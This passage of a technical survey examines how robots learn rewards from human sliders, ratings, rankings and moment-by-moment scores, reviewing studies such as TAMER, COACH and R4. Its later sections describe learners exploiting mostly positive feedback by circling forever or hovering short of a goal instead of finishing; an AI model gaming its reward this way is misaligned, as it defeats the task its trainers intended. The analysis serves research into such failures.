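They also prove that the loss of reward can be arbitrarily large at any alignment below 1. In tests that included the drink-serving trajectories from the slider study, the correlation between alignment and relative reward averaged 0.45 and varied widely between users. Relative reward is the more direct measure, but it applies only to the task used to calculate it.

### Two studies with people

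The studies with people used the drink-serving task. Wilde and colleagues recorded 120 trajectories of a real robot, which differed in the drink, the speed, the height of the arm, the orientation of the pan and whether the drink went over the pan or behind it. The online participants first wrote down what they wanted on each of these points, to encourage consistent answers, so they may have been more consistent than ordinary customers.

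Everyone answered ten questions for each method. They then watched the trajectory that the learned model ranked best for them and rated from 1 to 5 how well it fitted their preferences. They also answered ten more slider questions about random pairs, and the researchers used these answers only to test the model's predictions. The test score is the log-likelihood, the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the ten answers, and scores closer to zero are better.

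| Study | Method | Log-likelihood of held-out answers | Rating of the final trajectory |
|---|---|---|---|
| First (18 people) | Slider, information gain | −29.7 | 4.2 |
| First | Slider, random questions | −36.2 | 3.6 |
| First | Choices, random questions | −51.2 | 3.9 |
| Second (14 people) | Slider, information gain | −28.8 | 4.5 |
| Second | Choices, information gain | −46.0 | 4.2 |

Learning from the slider improved the predictions in both studies (p < 0.001) but did not clearly improve the trajectories. With random questions, people liked the trajectories learned from choices slightly better, and with information gain they liked those learned from the slider slightly better, but neither difference was statistically significant. Wilde and colleagues suggest that the task was too easy, since ten questions of either kind may be enough to find a good trajectory among 120. More generally,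 *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri et al., 2025) proves that a reward model with a small average error on test data can still lead to poor behaviour, mainly because training a policy leads it into situations that were rare in the data.

The prediction test favoured the slider because all the held-out answers were slider answers. Predicting a slider position requires knowing where the person saturates as well as what they prefer. Ten choices provide much less evidence about saturation than ten slider answers do, so a robot trained on choices could have learned the right weights and still predicted the wrong positions.

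Wilde and colleagues considered a version of this objection. They tested the first study's models, as trained after seven questions, on three slider answers and three choices. Both slider methods still did better than learning from choices (p < 0.05). But half of the test answers were slider answers, and these probably dominated the score, since a model can miss by much more over 21 positions than over three. A test on choices alone would have been more convincing.

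The model may also have put choices at a disadvantage by the way it represents them. In the version with a step of 1, a customer who makes no errors answers "about equal" whenever the difference is less than half the amount that would move the slider to its end. In the earlier example with α at 1, this customer would call B and C about equal, although B is worth 1 and C is worth 0. Real people probably use that answer only for smaller differences. If the researchers interpreted people's choices by this rule, as they seem to have done, the robot would have mistaken many mild preferences for strong ones.

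The simulations partly support this suspicion. When simulated customers were nearly as noisy as the real ones, the slider and choices predicted held-out answers almost equally well. The gap between them was large among real people, so something outside the model probably contributed to it.

Even the best predictions were poor. If the logarithms are natural, as is usual, a score of −29.7 over ten answers means that the model gave a typical answer a probability of about 5%, roughly the same as a blind guess among 21 positions. Wilde and colleagues chose σ by trying 20 values on the answers of three pilot participants and keeping the one that predicted best. That value, 0.35, is an error of three and a half steps on the slider, and they acknowledge that such a high value may mean the model is inaccurate.

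Participants found choices easier than the slider, rating their ease at 4.5 and 4.6 out of 5 in the two studies, compared with 3.8 and 3.6 for the slider (p < 0.01). Wilde and colleagues call the difference slight, though in the second study it was a full point. They had expected the slider to let people express themselves better, but the ratings for expressiveness did not differ significantly.

### Refining the model of the user

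Wilde and colleagues proposed estimating σ for each person during the session, or replacing the bell curve. Direct follow-ups are hard to find. *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (Bıyık, 2022) extends the slider method from weighted sums to any reward function with adjustable parameters, but keeps the same user model. Bıyık's later overview describes the slider without mentioning a newer version. Other researchers have worked on several of the model's weak points separately, mostly for other kinds of feedback.

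One assumption is that equal steps on the slider stand for equal differences in reward. *MAVRL* (Baur, Metz and colleagues, 2026) drops the equivalent assumption for ratings of single trajectories by allowing the boundaries between grades to be unevenly spaced. A slider model could do the same with reward differences. But a slider with 21 marks has 20 boundaries, or ten if the two sides mirror each other, and ten questions from one customer could not determine them all. Using the same boundaries for many customers would be more practical.

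The assumed shape of the errors can also be changed. *Inflated Discrete Beta Regression Models for Likert and Discrete Rating Scale Outcomes* (2014) points out that answers on a bounded scale are often lopsided and pile up at one end. It uses a distribution that stays within the scale and adds a separate probability for the mark where answers pile up. This would suit a customer who moves the slider all the way to one end for any clear preference. *Extended-support beta regression for [0, 1] responses* (2024) also deals with answers that can fall exactly on the ends of the scale. Bıyık's thesis reports a simpler change in a related method, which uses comparisons and grades to learn how a walking exoskeleton should move. There, a distribution that allows more large errors than the bell curve worked better.

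The slider model also assumes the same amount of noise in every answer. In *Perceptual adjustment queries and an inverted measurement paradigm for low-rank metric learning* (2023), people move a slider that changes an image and stop when they notice a transition. The model assumes their answers are precise when the image changes quickly and vague when it changes slowly. In *Vibrotactile Preference Learning* (2026), people choose between two vibrations and say how confident they are, and their confidence sets the noise for that answer. This separates uncertainty from a small difference in preference, which a slider alone can't do. A customer may leave the slider near the middle because the two deliveries are almost equally good or because they can't decide, and the slider model treats both as evidence of a small difference.

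Response times could show how strong a preference is without asking people to rate it. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) uses a model in which evidence for one option or the other builds up to a threshold, and builds faster when the options differ more in value. With a threshold of 1 and standard-size noise, doubling the rate from 2 to 4 raises the chance of choosing the better option from 98.2% to 99.97%, which is almost impossible to detect from choices. The average decision time falls from 0.48 to 0.25, which is much easier to measure. *ResponseRank* (2025) also learns preference strength from response times. With robot videos, though, people spend much of the response time watching, and the learner would have to separate that from the time they spend deciding.

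## Learning from scores given to single behaviours

A slider answer shows which of two deliveries is better and by how much, but not whether either is good. An absolute rating can show this because it applies to one delivery shown by itself. The learner then has to interpret the number.

A customer scores three deliveries 1, 2 and 5 out of 5. If the scores are quantities, the improvement from the second delivery to the third is three times the improvement from the first to the second. If they are bands, each score covers a range of returns, and the third delivery's return lies somewhere in the top range. If they are ranks, they show that the third delivery is the best and the first is the worst, but not by how much.

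### Scores as quantities

Treating scores as quantities turns reward learning into regression. Kreutzer and colleagues took this approach with ratings of translations, fitting their model by minimising squared error. The approach assumes that every step on the scale is the same size. Metz and colleagues tested it with simulated raters that divided the range of returns into ten equal parts, so the assumption was true by construction.

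They compared ratings with five other kinds of feedback: comparisons, demonstrations by an expert policy, corrections of a given trajectory, scores for groups of similar moments, and comparisons between such groups. For each kind, they generated 10,000 pieces of feedback on each of ten simulated tasks, fitted a reward model and trained a policy on it. Comparisons had no general advantage, since other kinds of feedback matched or beat them. Scores for groups of similar moments usually did best. This isn't very surprising, because a program calculated those scores by averaging the true rewards in each group. People would find such scores much harder to give.

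Comparisons had worked better than exact total rewards on Christiano and colleagues' robot tasks, perhaps because those totals varied widely. The ratings here all lay between 1 and 10, so they may have been easier to fit.

Metz and colleagues also added random errors to the feedback. The learned rewards then matched the true rewards less closely, and the drop was larger with ratings and comparisons than with scores for groups of moments. But a closer match did not always produce a better policy. On one task the learned rewards tracked the true ones well and the policy was still poor. On another the match was weak and the policy did almost as well as the expert. The simulated errors were simpler than real ones, with no drift, no harsh or lenient raters and no influence from what the rater had just seen, so the experiment shows what ratings can do under favourable conditions.

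### Scores as bands of returns

White, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning*, treat each score as a class, such as "bad", "neutral" or "good", that covers a band of returns. Their method repeats four steps:

1. Predict the return of every rated clip, and rescale the predictions so that the lowest is 0 and the highest is 1.
2. Sort the clips by predicted return, and place the boundaries so that each band contains as many clips as the rater put in that class.
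3. Calculate the chance that the rater would put each clip in each class.
4. Adjust the reward model to make the rater's actual choices more probable.

The third step uses this formula, where R is the clip's rescaled return and Bᵢ and Bᵢ₊₁ are the lower and upper boundaries of class i:

chance of class i = exp(−k(R − Bᵢ)(R − Bᵢ₊₁)) / (the sum of the same expression over all classes)

The product of the two brackets is negative when R lies inside a class's band and positive when R lies outside it, so the class whose band contains R gets the highest probability. The parameter k measures how closely the rater's choices follow the returns.

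Suppose six clips have rescaled returns of 0, 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.8 and 1, and the rater called three of them bad, two neutral and one good. The boundary between bad and neutral is halfway between the third and fourth clips, at 0.4, and the boundary between neutral and good is halfway between the fifth and sixth, at 0.9. If the rater called the clip at 0.8 bad, the formula with k at 10 gives that answer a probability of 2%, against 63% for neutral and 35% for good. Training therefore lowers the clip's predicted return.

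Matching the proportions allows for strict and lenient raters, since someone who calls most clips bad gets a "bad" band that holds most clips. But the widths of the bands come from the model's predictions. If the fourth clip had a predicted return of 0.7 instead of 0.5, the first boundary would move to 0.5 without any change in the ratings. A rater who thinks neutral clips are nearly as good as good ones cannot express this. Another option is to learn the boundaries from the data, as *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) does for graded comparisons.

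With only two classes and a boundary at B, the formula simplifies to

chance of "good" = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(R − B)))

This is the Bradley-Terry curve with the boundary in place of the second option. Calling a clip good is then like preferring it to an imaginary borderline clip. Fageot and colleagues combine ratings with comparisons in a similar way.

Because R never goes above 1, a low k makes the predicted rater very unreliable. With k at 1 and the boundary at 0.5, even the best clip in the set has only a 62% chance of being called good. Yet in *Performance Optimization of Ratings-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Rose, White and colleagues (2025) tried values from 0.1 to 10 and recommend staying near 1. At that setting, the formula is more a way of pushing returns in the right direction than a realistic description of a rater.

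Wu, White and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Task Reward Learning from Human Ratings*, object that this training ignores the order of the classes, so that it penalises mistaking a 3 for a 1 no more than mistaking it for a 4. That would be true of an ordinary classifier, but here all the probabilities depend on a single return. In the example, the clip that the rater called bad has a 2% chance of that rating at a return of 0.8 and a 0.2% chance at a return of 1, so the training penalises the larger mistake more.

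To fix the supposed problem, Wu and colleagues add a regression term that first converts each rating with a logarithm. If a clip lasts 50 steps and the rating counts once per step, their formula turns ratings of 0, 1 and 2 into targets of about 0, 3.3 and 3.9. The gap between 0 and 1 is then nearly five times the gap between 1 and 2. They chose the logarithm to keep training stable, not because raters see the gaps this way. The combined method beat the original on six simulated tasks, but a program supplied the ratings, so the tests don't show whether the conversion suits ratings from people.

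### How many classes to offer

With more classes, a rater can express finer differences but has more classes to tell apart. In one test by White and colleagues, an author of the paper rated clips of a simulated running robot called Cheetah, using two to eight classes. Three to seven classes worked better than two or eight. White and colleagues suggest that people struggle to attach a clear meaning to each class when there are too many. This is plausible, but the test had only one rater and three training runs for each number of classes, which is too few to show where the limit lies.

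The effect of the number of classes varies between experiments, even with simulated raters, which have no trouble telling classes apart. In White and colleagues' simulations, adding classes improved the results for a two-legged walking robot and worsened them for a four-legged one. Rose and colleagues found that more classes helped the four-legged robot, which scored 478 with six classes and 149 with two when k was 1. They also raised Cheetah's score with two classes from 130 to almost 300 by changing only the activation function, the formula that each unit of the neural network applies to its input. An apparent effect of the number of classes may therefore depend on unrelated settings.

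Some of the trouble arises because people use the classes unevenly. They usually rate early in training, when the robot does almost everything badly, so the better classes stay nearly empty. Reward models learn from small batches of clips, and when a batch contains only bad clips, the model assigns the whole range of returns to "bad". *Enhancing Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning to Effectively Leverage Feedback from Large Vision-Language Models* (Luu, Lee and colleagues, 2025) addressed this by drawing clips from every class for each batch.

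Luu and colleagues used Gemini, an AI model that can interpret images, as the rater. Two classes worked best when the robot had to sweep a puck into a hole, and three worked best when it had to open a drawer. Four did worse on both tasks. They explain that the puck is either in the hole or not, while a drawer can be partly open. If they are right, the best number of classes depends on how many levels of success the rater can recognise in the task.

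### Rating one clip or comparing two

White and colleagues also recruited 20 people for a study of three simulated robots. Each person spent 30 minutes rating single clips and 30 minutes comparing pairs, in random order. The clips were one or two seconds long. People gave 14.03 ratings a minute (about 4.3 seconds each) and 8.7 comparisons a minute (about 6.9 seconds each). Comparisons took longer because each involved two clips, since people got through more clips per minute when comparing (17.4).

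The ratings in this study had only two classes, so it compares judging one clip with judging two and does not test finer ratings. Both kinds of answer carry at most one bit. If nine clips in ten were bad, a rating would carry only about half a bit, and 14 ratings would give less information than 8.7 evenly balanced comparisons. More classes would raise the maximum for a rating and might not slow people down much, because participants in Yu and colleagues' study took almost the same time to give scores from 0 to 10 as to press good/bad buttons.

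White and colleagues could measure performance on two of the robots with a built-in reward that they withheld from the learner. Policies trained on ratings did about as well as those trained on comparisons, or better. The advantage was clearer among the best three participants for each robot, but this result leaves out the people who did badly, so it is little evidence about ordinary users. Participants in the third group taught a one-legged robot to do a backflip. Both methods succeeded, and White and colleagues preferred the backflip learned from ratings.

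In the questionnaires, people found comparing more demanding and more discouraging than rating, but they liked the two methods equally. One person preferred comparing because it was more challenging.

Luu and colleagues tested ratings and comparisons with the same number of questions, rather than the same amount of time. Ratings did better than every rival method on six of seven kinds of task. On household tasks, where the budget allowed only 75 comparisons per task, learning from comparisons almost failed. These results favour ratings when the number of questions is limited, at least with an AI model as the rater.

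Scores also let a learner compare each trajectory with all the others. Ten trajectories shown in separate pairs give five comparisons, but ten different scores imply an order for all 45 possible pairs. *Boosting Feedback Efficiency of Interactive Reinforcement Learning by Adaptive Learning from Scores* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2023) uses this to train a Bradley-Terry model on scores from 0 to 10. To help people score consistently, its program shows earlier trajectories alongside each new one and lets people correct old scores.

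The method of Liu and colleagues keeps some of the spacing between scores. It sets a target for how certain the model should be that the higher-scoring trajectory is better, and the target rises with the gap:

target = 1 − 1 / (2 × (gap + 2)²)

A score gap of 1 gives a target of 94.4%, and a gap of 10 gives 99.7%. On the Bradley-Terry curve, these correspond to reward leads of 2.8 and 5.7, so a gap ten times larger only roughly doubles the reward lead. Liu and colleagues meant the gap to express confidence in the order of the two trajectories, not how much better one is.

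### Scores as ranks

Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor drop the spacing in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*. Their method, called R4, draws one trajectory at random from each class and ranks them by predicted return, starting from 0 for the lowest. The penalty is the average squared difference between each trajectory's rank and its class number, which also starts from 0.

Suppose the three trajectories belong to classes 1, 2 and 0, and the model gives them ranks 0, 2 and 1. It has put the middle and worst trajectories the wrong way round. The penalty is

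((0 − 1)² + (2 − 2)² + (1 − 0)²) / 3 = 2/3

If the predicted returns were in the right order, the penalty would be 0, whether they were 1, 2 and 3 or 1, 2 and 300.

An ordinary rank stays the same when a return changes slightly, then jumps when one return overtakes another, so it gives the training algorithm no indication of which way to adjust the rewards. R4 therefore uses soft ranks, which can take fractional values and change smoothly with the returns. It repeats the draw 64 times per update to make training more stable.

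Kharyal and colleagues prove that the reward functions with the lowest possible penalty are exactly those that give every trajectory in a higher class a larger return than every trajectory in a lower class. They call this set complete, because it leaves out no reward function that fits the ratings, and minimal, because it includes none that conflicts with them. The theorem depends on three assumptions:

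- The rater has a fixed reward function, and each class covers a range of its returns, with no errors in the ratings.
- The reward model is able to represent that function.
- The soft ranks equal the true ranks.

They then relax the third assumption by allowing each soft rank to be wrong by a limited amount, up to about 0.41 of a place when there are four classes.

The first assumption is much harder to satisfy with people. In a separate analysis of random errors, Kharyal and colleagues show that R4 is trained towards each trajectory's average class number, so it recovers the right order if better trajectories get higher ratings on average. But this makes the spacing between classes matter again. Suppose a rater puts one trajectory in class 0 half the time and in class 3 the other half, and always puts another in class 1. The averages are 1.5 and 1, so R4 would be trained to rank the first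 trajectory higher, which is justified only if the classes are evenly spaced.

### How a band can exclude the true reward

The class probabilities in White and colleagues' method can lead the learner to change a return that is already correct. Suppose there are five classes, with boundaries at every 0.2, and k is 30. A clip whose true return is 0.38 belongs in the second class, from 0.2 to 0.4, and the formula gives that class a probability of 51%. Moving the clip's return to 0.3, the middle of the class, raises the probability to 62%, which improves the learner's fit.

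A class may contain clips of quite different quality, but the method pulls their returns towards the same point. Kharyal and colleagues use this kind of case to prove that the rater's true reward function need not be among the best-fitting solutions, even when every rating is correct. For the lowest and highest classes, the method pulls returns towards the ends of the whole range, although both papers describe the point as the middle of the band. The formula gives a clip in the top class a 76% chance of being rated very good at a return of 0.9, the middle of its band, and a 92% chance at a return of 1.

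Regression has a similar effect, since it pulls the predicted return of every trajectory scored 4 towards 4. R4 does not specify how trajectories within a class differ, but it lets the reward model give them different returns. White and colleagues acknowledge that their method learns a less refined reward than comparisons might, and suggest starting with ratings and adding comparisons later.

### Tests of R4

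To isolate the effect of the new penalty, Kharyal and colleagues first trained both methods on the same simulated ratings, with equal numbers of trajectories in every class. R4 did better on all three tasks. On each task, the difference was statistically significant for either the final return or the speed of learning, but not for both. The paper's text gives p < 0.03 throughout, but its table gives 0.04 and 0.053 for the task in which a robot arm reaches for a target.

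They then collected simulated feedback during training, giving every method the same number of ratings or comparisons. The table shows the average final return over five runs, using the best of three comparison methods for each task.

| Task | R4 | White and colleagues' method | Best comparison method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-legged robot, walking | 737 | 77 | 627 |
| Two-legged robot, standing | 594 | 239 | 293 |
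| Cheetah, running | 748 | 111 | 502 |
| Four-legged robot, walking | 501 | 438 | 142 |
| Four-legged robot, running | 451 | 467 | 215 |
| Humanoid robot, standing | 537 | 5 | 30 |

R4 did significantly better than every other method on four of the six tasks and about as well as White and colleagues' method on the two four-legged tasks. Its penalty may not explain all of this advantage, because R4 also collected more feedback early in training and chose its clips differently. Removing both features made little difference on two of the three tasks where Kharyal and colleagues tried it.

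The simulated raters also used many classes of very uneven width. For the walking robot, they began with 16 classes, the narrowest covering 10 points of return and the widest 200. A learner that treated the class numbers as quantities would have counted all the classes as equal steps. R4 needed only the order of the classes, so it could use fine distinctions among bad trajectories without exaggerating how much they mattered.

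In another simulation, Kharyal and colleagues moved some ratings up or down by one class. On the single task they tried, R4 with 80% of the ratings changed did about as well as White and colleagues' method with 10% changed.

Eight people then rated clips of the reaching arm, a hopping robot or both. They chose their own number of classes, from 4 to 12, and used them very unevenly, with some classes containing a single clip. Each reward model learned from 100 ratings by one person, so differences between people's scales did not matter. For the arm, where returns closer to zero are better, R4 averaged −27.7, compared with −44.6 for White and colleagues' method. For the hopping robot, R4 averaged 1,410, compared with 724 for the other method. Both differences were significant (p < 0.006). On the reaching task, R4 did only slightly worse with human ratings than with simulated ones.

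This is encouraging, because the ratings came from people who had not agreed on a scale. But seven of the eight raters named a branch of computing as their expertise, and the study did not include a method based on comparisons. Classes of uneven size could also make R4 less reliable on other data. If a class contains only one clip, every draw includes that clip, so one mistaken rating can have a large influence.

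R4 discards the spacing between scores, so a rater's steps don't have to be equal, and it doesn't matter whether they call the best clip 5 or 50. However, Kharyal and colleagues did not compare R4 with regression on the same ratings, so their results do not show whether using the spacing would have helped.

Discarding it matters when the robot must weigh risks. In the earlier stove example, the robot should go around the stove if a collision, a safe trip and a quick, clean trip are worth 0, 8 and 10, but over it if the quick, clean trip is worth 12. R4 allows both sets of rewards, even if the customer's original scores were 1, 8 and 9 out of 10, which suggested that the last two trips were almost equally good.

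The order of whole trajectories can restore some of this information when rewards add up over time. Suppose a collision is worth zero. If a rater ranks two trips around the stove above one clean trip over it plus one collision, a trip around must be worth more than half as much as a clean trip over. R4 can learn this from the order alone, but only if the rater has seen trajectories that combine the outcomes in this way.

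## Scores given moment by moment, and where zero lies

A score for a whole delivery does not show which part of it was good. Scores given while the robot works can supply that detail, but they typically arrive 0.2 to 0.8 seconds after the event. A robot that acts 30 times a second has taken another 6 to 24 actions by then, so the learner has to infer which action the person was scoring, in addition to the harder problem of inferring what the score measures.

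Suppose a robot carrying a drink comes to a fork. Turning back would lead to a total future reward of 0, the long route to 6 and the short route to 10. The turn itself earns nothing. The robot takes the long route, and the watching customer gives it a score, which could stand for any of these quantities:

| Quantity | If the robot usually turns back | If it usually takes the short route |
|---|---|---|
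| Immediate reward: what this moment is worth by itself | 0 | 0 |
| Return: this moment and everything after it | 6 | 6 |
| Advantage: the return compared with the robot's usual behaviour | +6 | −4 |
| Regret, with a minus sign: the return compared with the best possible | −4 | −4 |

Standard reinforcement learning treats each score as an immediate reward and adds the scores up over time. If the rater has already taken future effects into account, the learner will count them twice.

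### TAMER and COACH

Knox and Stone designed TAMER, the method behind their Tetris program of 2008, for a trainer who thinks ahead. It works as follows:

1. It predicts the score the trainer would give to each available action.
2. It takes the action with the highest prediction.
3. If the trainer gives a score, it adjusts the prediction towards that score. If not, it changes nothing, because the trainer may have stopped paying attention.

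TAMER chooses the action with the highest predicted score, without adding up future scores. Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, argue that an attentive person can weigh an action's long-term effects and score it within moments, so the score already labels the action as good or bad. When actions come too quickly to score one by one, TAMER spreads each score over recent actions. It usually needs no separate rule for trying new actions, because repeated criticism lowers an action's predicted score until another action's is higher.

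Only the order of the predictions in each situation affects what the robot does, so TAMER needs little cardinal information. But the trainer must keep giving the same action roughly the same score.

In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) tested whether people do this. Participants trained a virtual dog to reach a yellow square as fast as possible without stepping on green ones. After every step, they moved a slider between −50 and 50, with labels such as scolding, a mild electric shock, praise and treats. In the first two rounds, depending on the group, the dog walked straight across the green squares, took a safe detour or took the shortest safe path. In the third round, every dog took the detour.

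Everyone saw the same first step in that round, but its average score was 9.8 in the group used to a bad dog, −18.3 in the group used to detours and −10.8 in the group used to a good dog. Only the first group differed significantly from the others (p < 0.01 for both). People's feedback therefore depended on the dog's current policy as well as on the action.

MacGlashan and colleagues concluded that people's scores resemble advantages, and built a method called COACH on that idea. COACH does not predict scores. It uses each one to adjust the policy directly:

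change in policy = step size × score × direction that makes the action more likely

Praise makes the action more likely, criticism makes it less likely, and silence changes nothing. If the scores equal the advantages, this rule leads to a policy that no small change would improve. Scoring by advantage would also explain why a trainer might praise an action less as the robot adopts it, since an action the robot always takes has an advantage of zero, and why a trainer might praise the long route at first and criticise it later, as in the table.

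The dog experiment only partly supports this reading. The group used to detours should have scored another detour at about 0, because the dog was behaving as usual, and the group used to a good dog should have scored it most harshly. Neither happened. Perhaps people punished the detour as a mistake unless it improved on something worse.

In a test on a small wheeled robot, one of the researchers sent scores of +1, +4 or −1 from a game controller. COACH learned five behaviours, each in under two minutes. TAMER learned the three simple ones but not the two that the trainer built up from parts. TAMER also tended to forget what it had learned. In one demonstration, the trainer praised the robot many times in quick succession for staying still near a ball, then taught it to drive forward when it saw a cylinder. When both objects were present, the robot correctly stayed still, but it drove off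 after the trainer praised it once. The single press gave a lower score than TAMER had learned to predict for staying, so its prediction for staying fell below its prediction for driving.

The trainer knew both methods and favoured techniques that suit COACH, so the test is weak evidence about ordinary users. But it shows that a method that takes the size of a score literally can treat praise as criticism. A later version of COACH for deep networks, in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019), accepts only −1, 0 and 1, so a single score can indicate direction but not size.

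### What people seem to be judging

An agent can learn badly if its algorithm misinterprets the scores. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (Shah, Halpern and colleagues, 2021) tested this with a program that scored agents in a grid of 100 squares by immediate reward, by whether each action was correct, or by advantage. TAMER did well with scores for correctness but badly with immediate rewards, because it did not account for anything beyond the next step. In this simple task, all three kinds of score worked with Q-learning, a standard method that adds up rewards over time, and with E-COACH, a version of COACH revised to account for discounting.

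People rarely seem to give immediate rewards. Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019), in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, describe an owner who gives a dog a biscuit for each step along the path to the house. If the dog takes a biscuit to mean "correct", it will learn to walk to the house. If it wants as many biscuits as possible, it will walk back without penalty and earn the same biscuits again. An owner who thought of biscuits as incentives would notice this and either stop rewarding the intermediate steps or punish walking back enough to cancel the gain.

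Ho and colleagues ran three sets of experiments with virtual dogs. In some, the dog learned by maximising its feedback. People had a strong bias towards using feedback to communicate which actions were correct. The same may apply when the learner is human. Sarin, Ho and colleagues (2021) found in *Punishment is Organized around Principles of Communicative Inference* that people expect a harmless punishment with a clear message to work as well as a harmful one.

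This is good evidence against treating scores as rewards to add up. It does not show which of the other quantities people have in mind, because return, advantage and regret can all identify the correct action.

Some feedback fits none of these readings. Thomaz and colleagues let the people teaching Sophie to bake attach a score to an object in the kitchen. The instructions described scores as feedback, but 15 of the 18 participants praised the bowl or the tray while it sat empty on the shelf, which made sense only as a hint to pick it up. The number of scores per action also rose over the first three quarters of training, apparently because people realised their scores were working, whereas the advantage reading would suggest that people give less feedback as Sophie improves.

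The best evidence for regret comes from comparisons of recorded clips. In one clip, a car speeds towards a brick wall but has not hit it yet. In another, a car scrapes a wall and escapes a crash. The first has the higher total reward so far, but most people would probably prefer the second. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that people choose the clip with less regret. When actions have predictable results, this is

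regret = best return available at the start − (rewards in the clip + best return available at the end)

If the first car could have earned 10 at the start, earns 0 during the clip and can now expect −50 at best, its regret is 10 − (0 − 50) = 60.

Participants learned to steer a delivery van around a grid, with rewards in dollars, and 50 people provided 1,812 comparisons between clips. Regret predicted their choices modestly better than the total reward of each clip did. The average error was 0.57 for regret, 0.62 for total reward and 0.69 for guessing, which means that the regret model gave a typical answer a probability of about 57%, compared with 54% for total reward and 50% for guessing. Participants had driven the van themselves and knew what everything was worth, so they could see where a clip was heading. Someone new to a task may find it harder to judge what the best behaviour would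 have been.

People may not all judge the same quantity even when they have the same goal. In *When Teaching A Robot, People Employ Different Feedback Strategies*, Georgiou, Wang and colleagues (2025) had 36 people score a robot from 1 to 10 as it played Set, a game where players look for three cards that fit together. The robot's wrong answers could include some of the right cards or satisfy some of the rules for a match. Nine people gave partial credit only for right cards, seven only for satisfying rules, and 20 for both.

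Georgiou and colleagues then built a formula for each person that imitated their scoring, used it to score 10 million simulated boards, and trained a neural network on the results. The networks found the right cards on between 3.2% and 100% of new boards. Anyone who gives credit for either kind of partial success will score the correct answer highest, so the networks' results probably differed because people scored wrong answers differently. People who knew more about machine learning were not significantly better teachers.

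Telling people exactly what to judge can reduce the confusion. In reward sketching, which Cabi, Gómez Colmenarejo and colleagues introduced in *Scaling Data-Driven Robotics with Reward Sketching and Batch Reinforcement Learning* (2019), a person watches a recorded video and draws a curve with the mouse to show how close the robot is to finishing its task. The reward model learns mainly from the order of values within each video. If the curve is clearly higher at one moment than at another, the predicted reward should be higher too. People rating recordings also don't have to keep up with a moving robot, and most later work on reward learning uses recordings. But progress is closer to a return than to an immediate reward, since it describes how near the robot is to success. A robot trained to maximize the sum of these values could do well by hovering just short of the goal, unless it keeps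 receiving the top value after finishing.

### Zero is the value of having stopped

Rewards stop when a task ends, so a learner that adds up rewards compares every score with the zero it gets for each later step.

If the robot works for ever, the position of zero makes no difference. Adding a constant c to every reward adds the same amount to the return of every policy:

c + γc + γ²c + … = c / (1 − γ)

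If the task ends after n steps, the constant adds

c × (1 − γⁿ) / (1 − γ)

Adding a constant to every reward changes an episode's total by an amount that grows with the episode's length, so a positive constant favours longer episodes and a negative one favours shorter ones. For example, if a robot loses 1 for every step it takes to reach a table, then without discounting a five-step route is worth −5 and a nine-step route −9, so the robot takes the shorter one. Adding 2 to every reward makes the routes worth 5 and 9, and the robot then does best by never reaching the table.

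Praise can have the same effect. Suppose a customer gives a robot 0.2 for every step that looks sensible and 1 for finishing, with a discount of 0.95. The robot can finish now or walk in a circle that looks sensible throughout. Circling forever is worth 0.2 / (1 − 0.95) = 4, four times as much as finishing now. Circling for n steps and then finishing is worth 4 − 3 × 0.95ⁿ, which is 2.2 after ten steps, and the robot always gains by circling longer. To prevent this, the customer would have to give more than 4 for finishing, or more than 20 if the discount were 0.99.

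Marking actions as right or wrong leaves the problem in place. Shah and colleagues prove that a learner can safely add up marks of 1 for right and 0 for wrong, because it earns the most by being right at every step. But they assume that the marks never stop. If three right steps in a row end the task and the discount is 0.95, a learner earns 2.85 by finishing and about 10 by alternating between right and wrong steps forever.

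A rating scale from 0 to 10 has no negative scores, so even a 2 for poor work makes continuing better than stopping. Yu and colleagues subtracted 5 from such scores in their tests. Comparisons of equally long clips can't show where zero lies either if people judge the clips by total reward, because adding a constant to the reward at every step changes both totals by the same amount. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues report that reward functions learned from such comparisons performed catastrophically in tasks that could end, unless the researchers corrected for the unknown constant.

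### How often praise creates a loop

The loop matters in practice because trainers tend to praise more than they criticise. In Thomaz and colleagues' kitchen experiment, 69.8% of the scores were positive on average, and most people already leaned towards praise in the first quarter of training, when Sophie was at her worst. Knox and Stone (2014), in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, looked back at 46 people who had trained programs to play Tetris or drive a simulated car up a hill. Of these, 45 gave more praise than criticism and one gave equal amounts. Eight of the Tetris trainers gave more praise than criticism even though their programs could not clear ten lines in a game.

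Knox and Stone first tested 19 reward models that people had trained on the car task, using each with a range of discounts. All 19 cars did as badly as the test allowed with no discounting, and 18 did at a discount of 0.99. The cars also collected more predicted praise as they got worse at the task, as one would expect if they had found loops.

These people had trained a program that tried to maximize only the next score, so they might have behaved differently with one that also took later scores into account. Knox and Stone tested this by having new participants on Mechanical Turk teach a simulated robot to find water in a grid of 30 squares. The shortest route took 19 steps. Participants pressed one key for +1 and another for −1, and the robot planned its route using a model of their scores. Each person trained it with one of five discount factors, from 0 (only the next score counts) to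 1 (all future scores count equally), until it had reached the water five times or taken 300 steps. After exclusions, 42 people remained.

Success fell as the discount factor rose. The share of robots that reached the water all five times was significantly higher at a discount factor of 0 than at 0.9 (p = 0.03) or 1 (p = 0.0006). Two thirds of the trainers gave more praise than criticism. In 35 of the 42 reward models (83.3%), the robot could find a loop that earned more praise than criticism, so without discounting it would have circled forever. Even among the trainers who mostly criticised, half had created such a loop.

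People adapted. Everyone at a discount of 0 gave mostly praise, while most of those at 0.99 or 1 gave mostly criticism. One trainer said the robot responded only to the punishment key. But adapting was often not enough, and it made people teach in a way they would not have chosen.

### Moving zero, or making it matter less

The simplest remedy is to shorten the horizon by lowering the discount factor. In the example with praise of 0.2, any discount factor below 0.8 makes finishing worth more than circling. Earlier systems had mostly used low discount factors without explaining why. Sophie's was 0.75, and TAMER's is effectively 0. But with a short horizon, the trainer has to direct every step, and the robot may learn a route without learning the goal.

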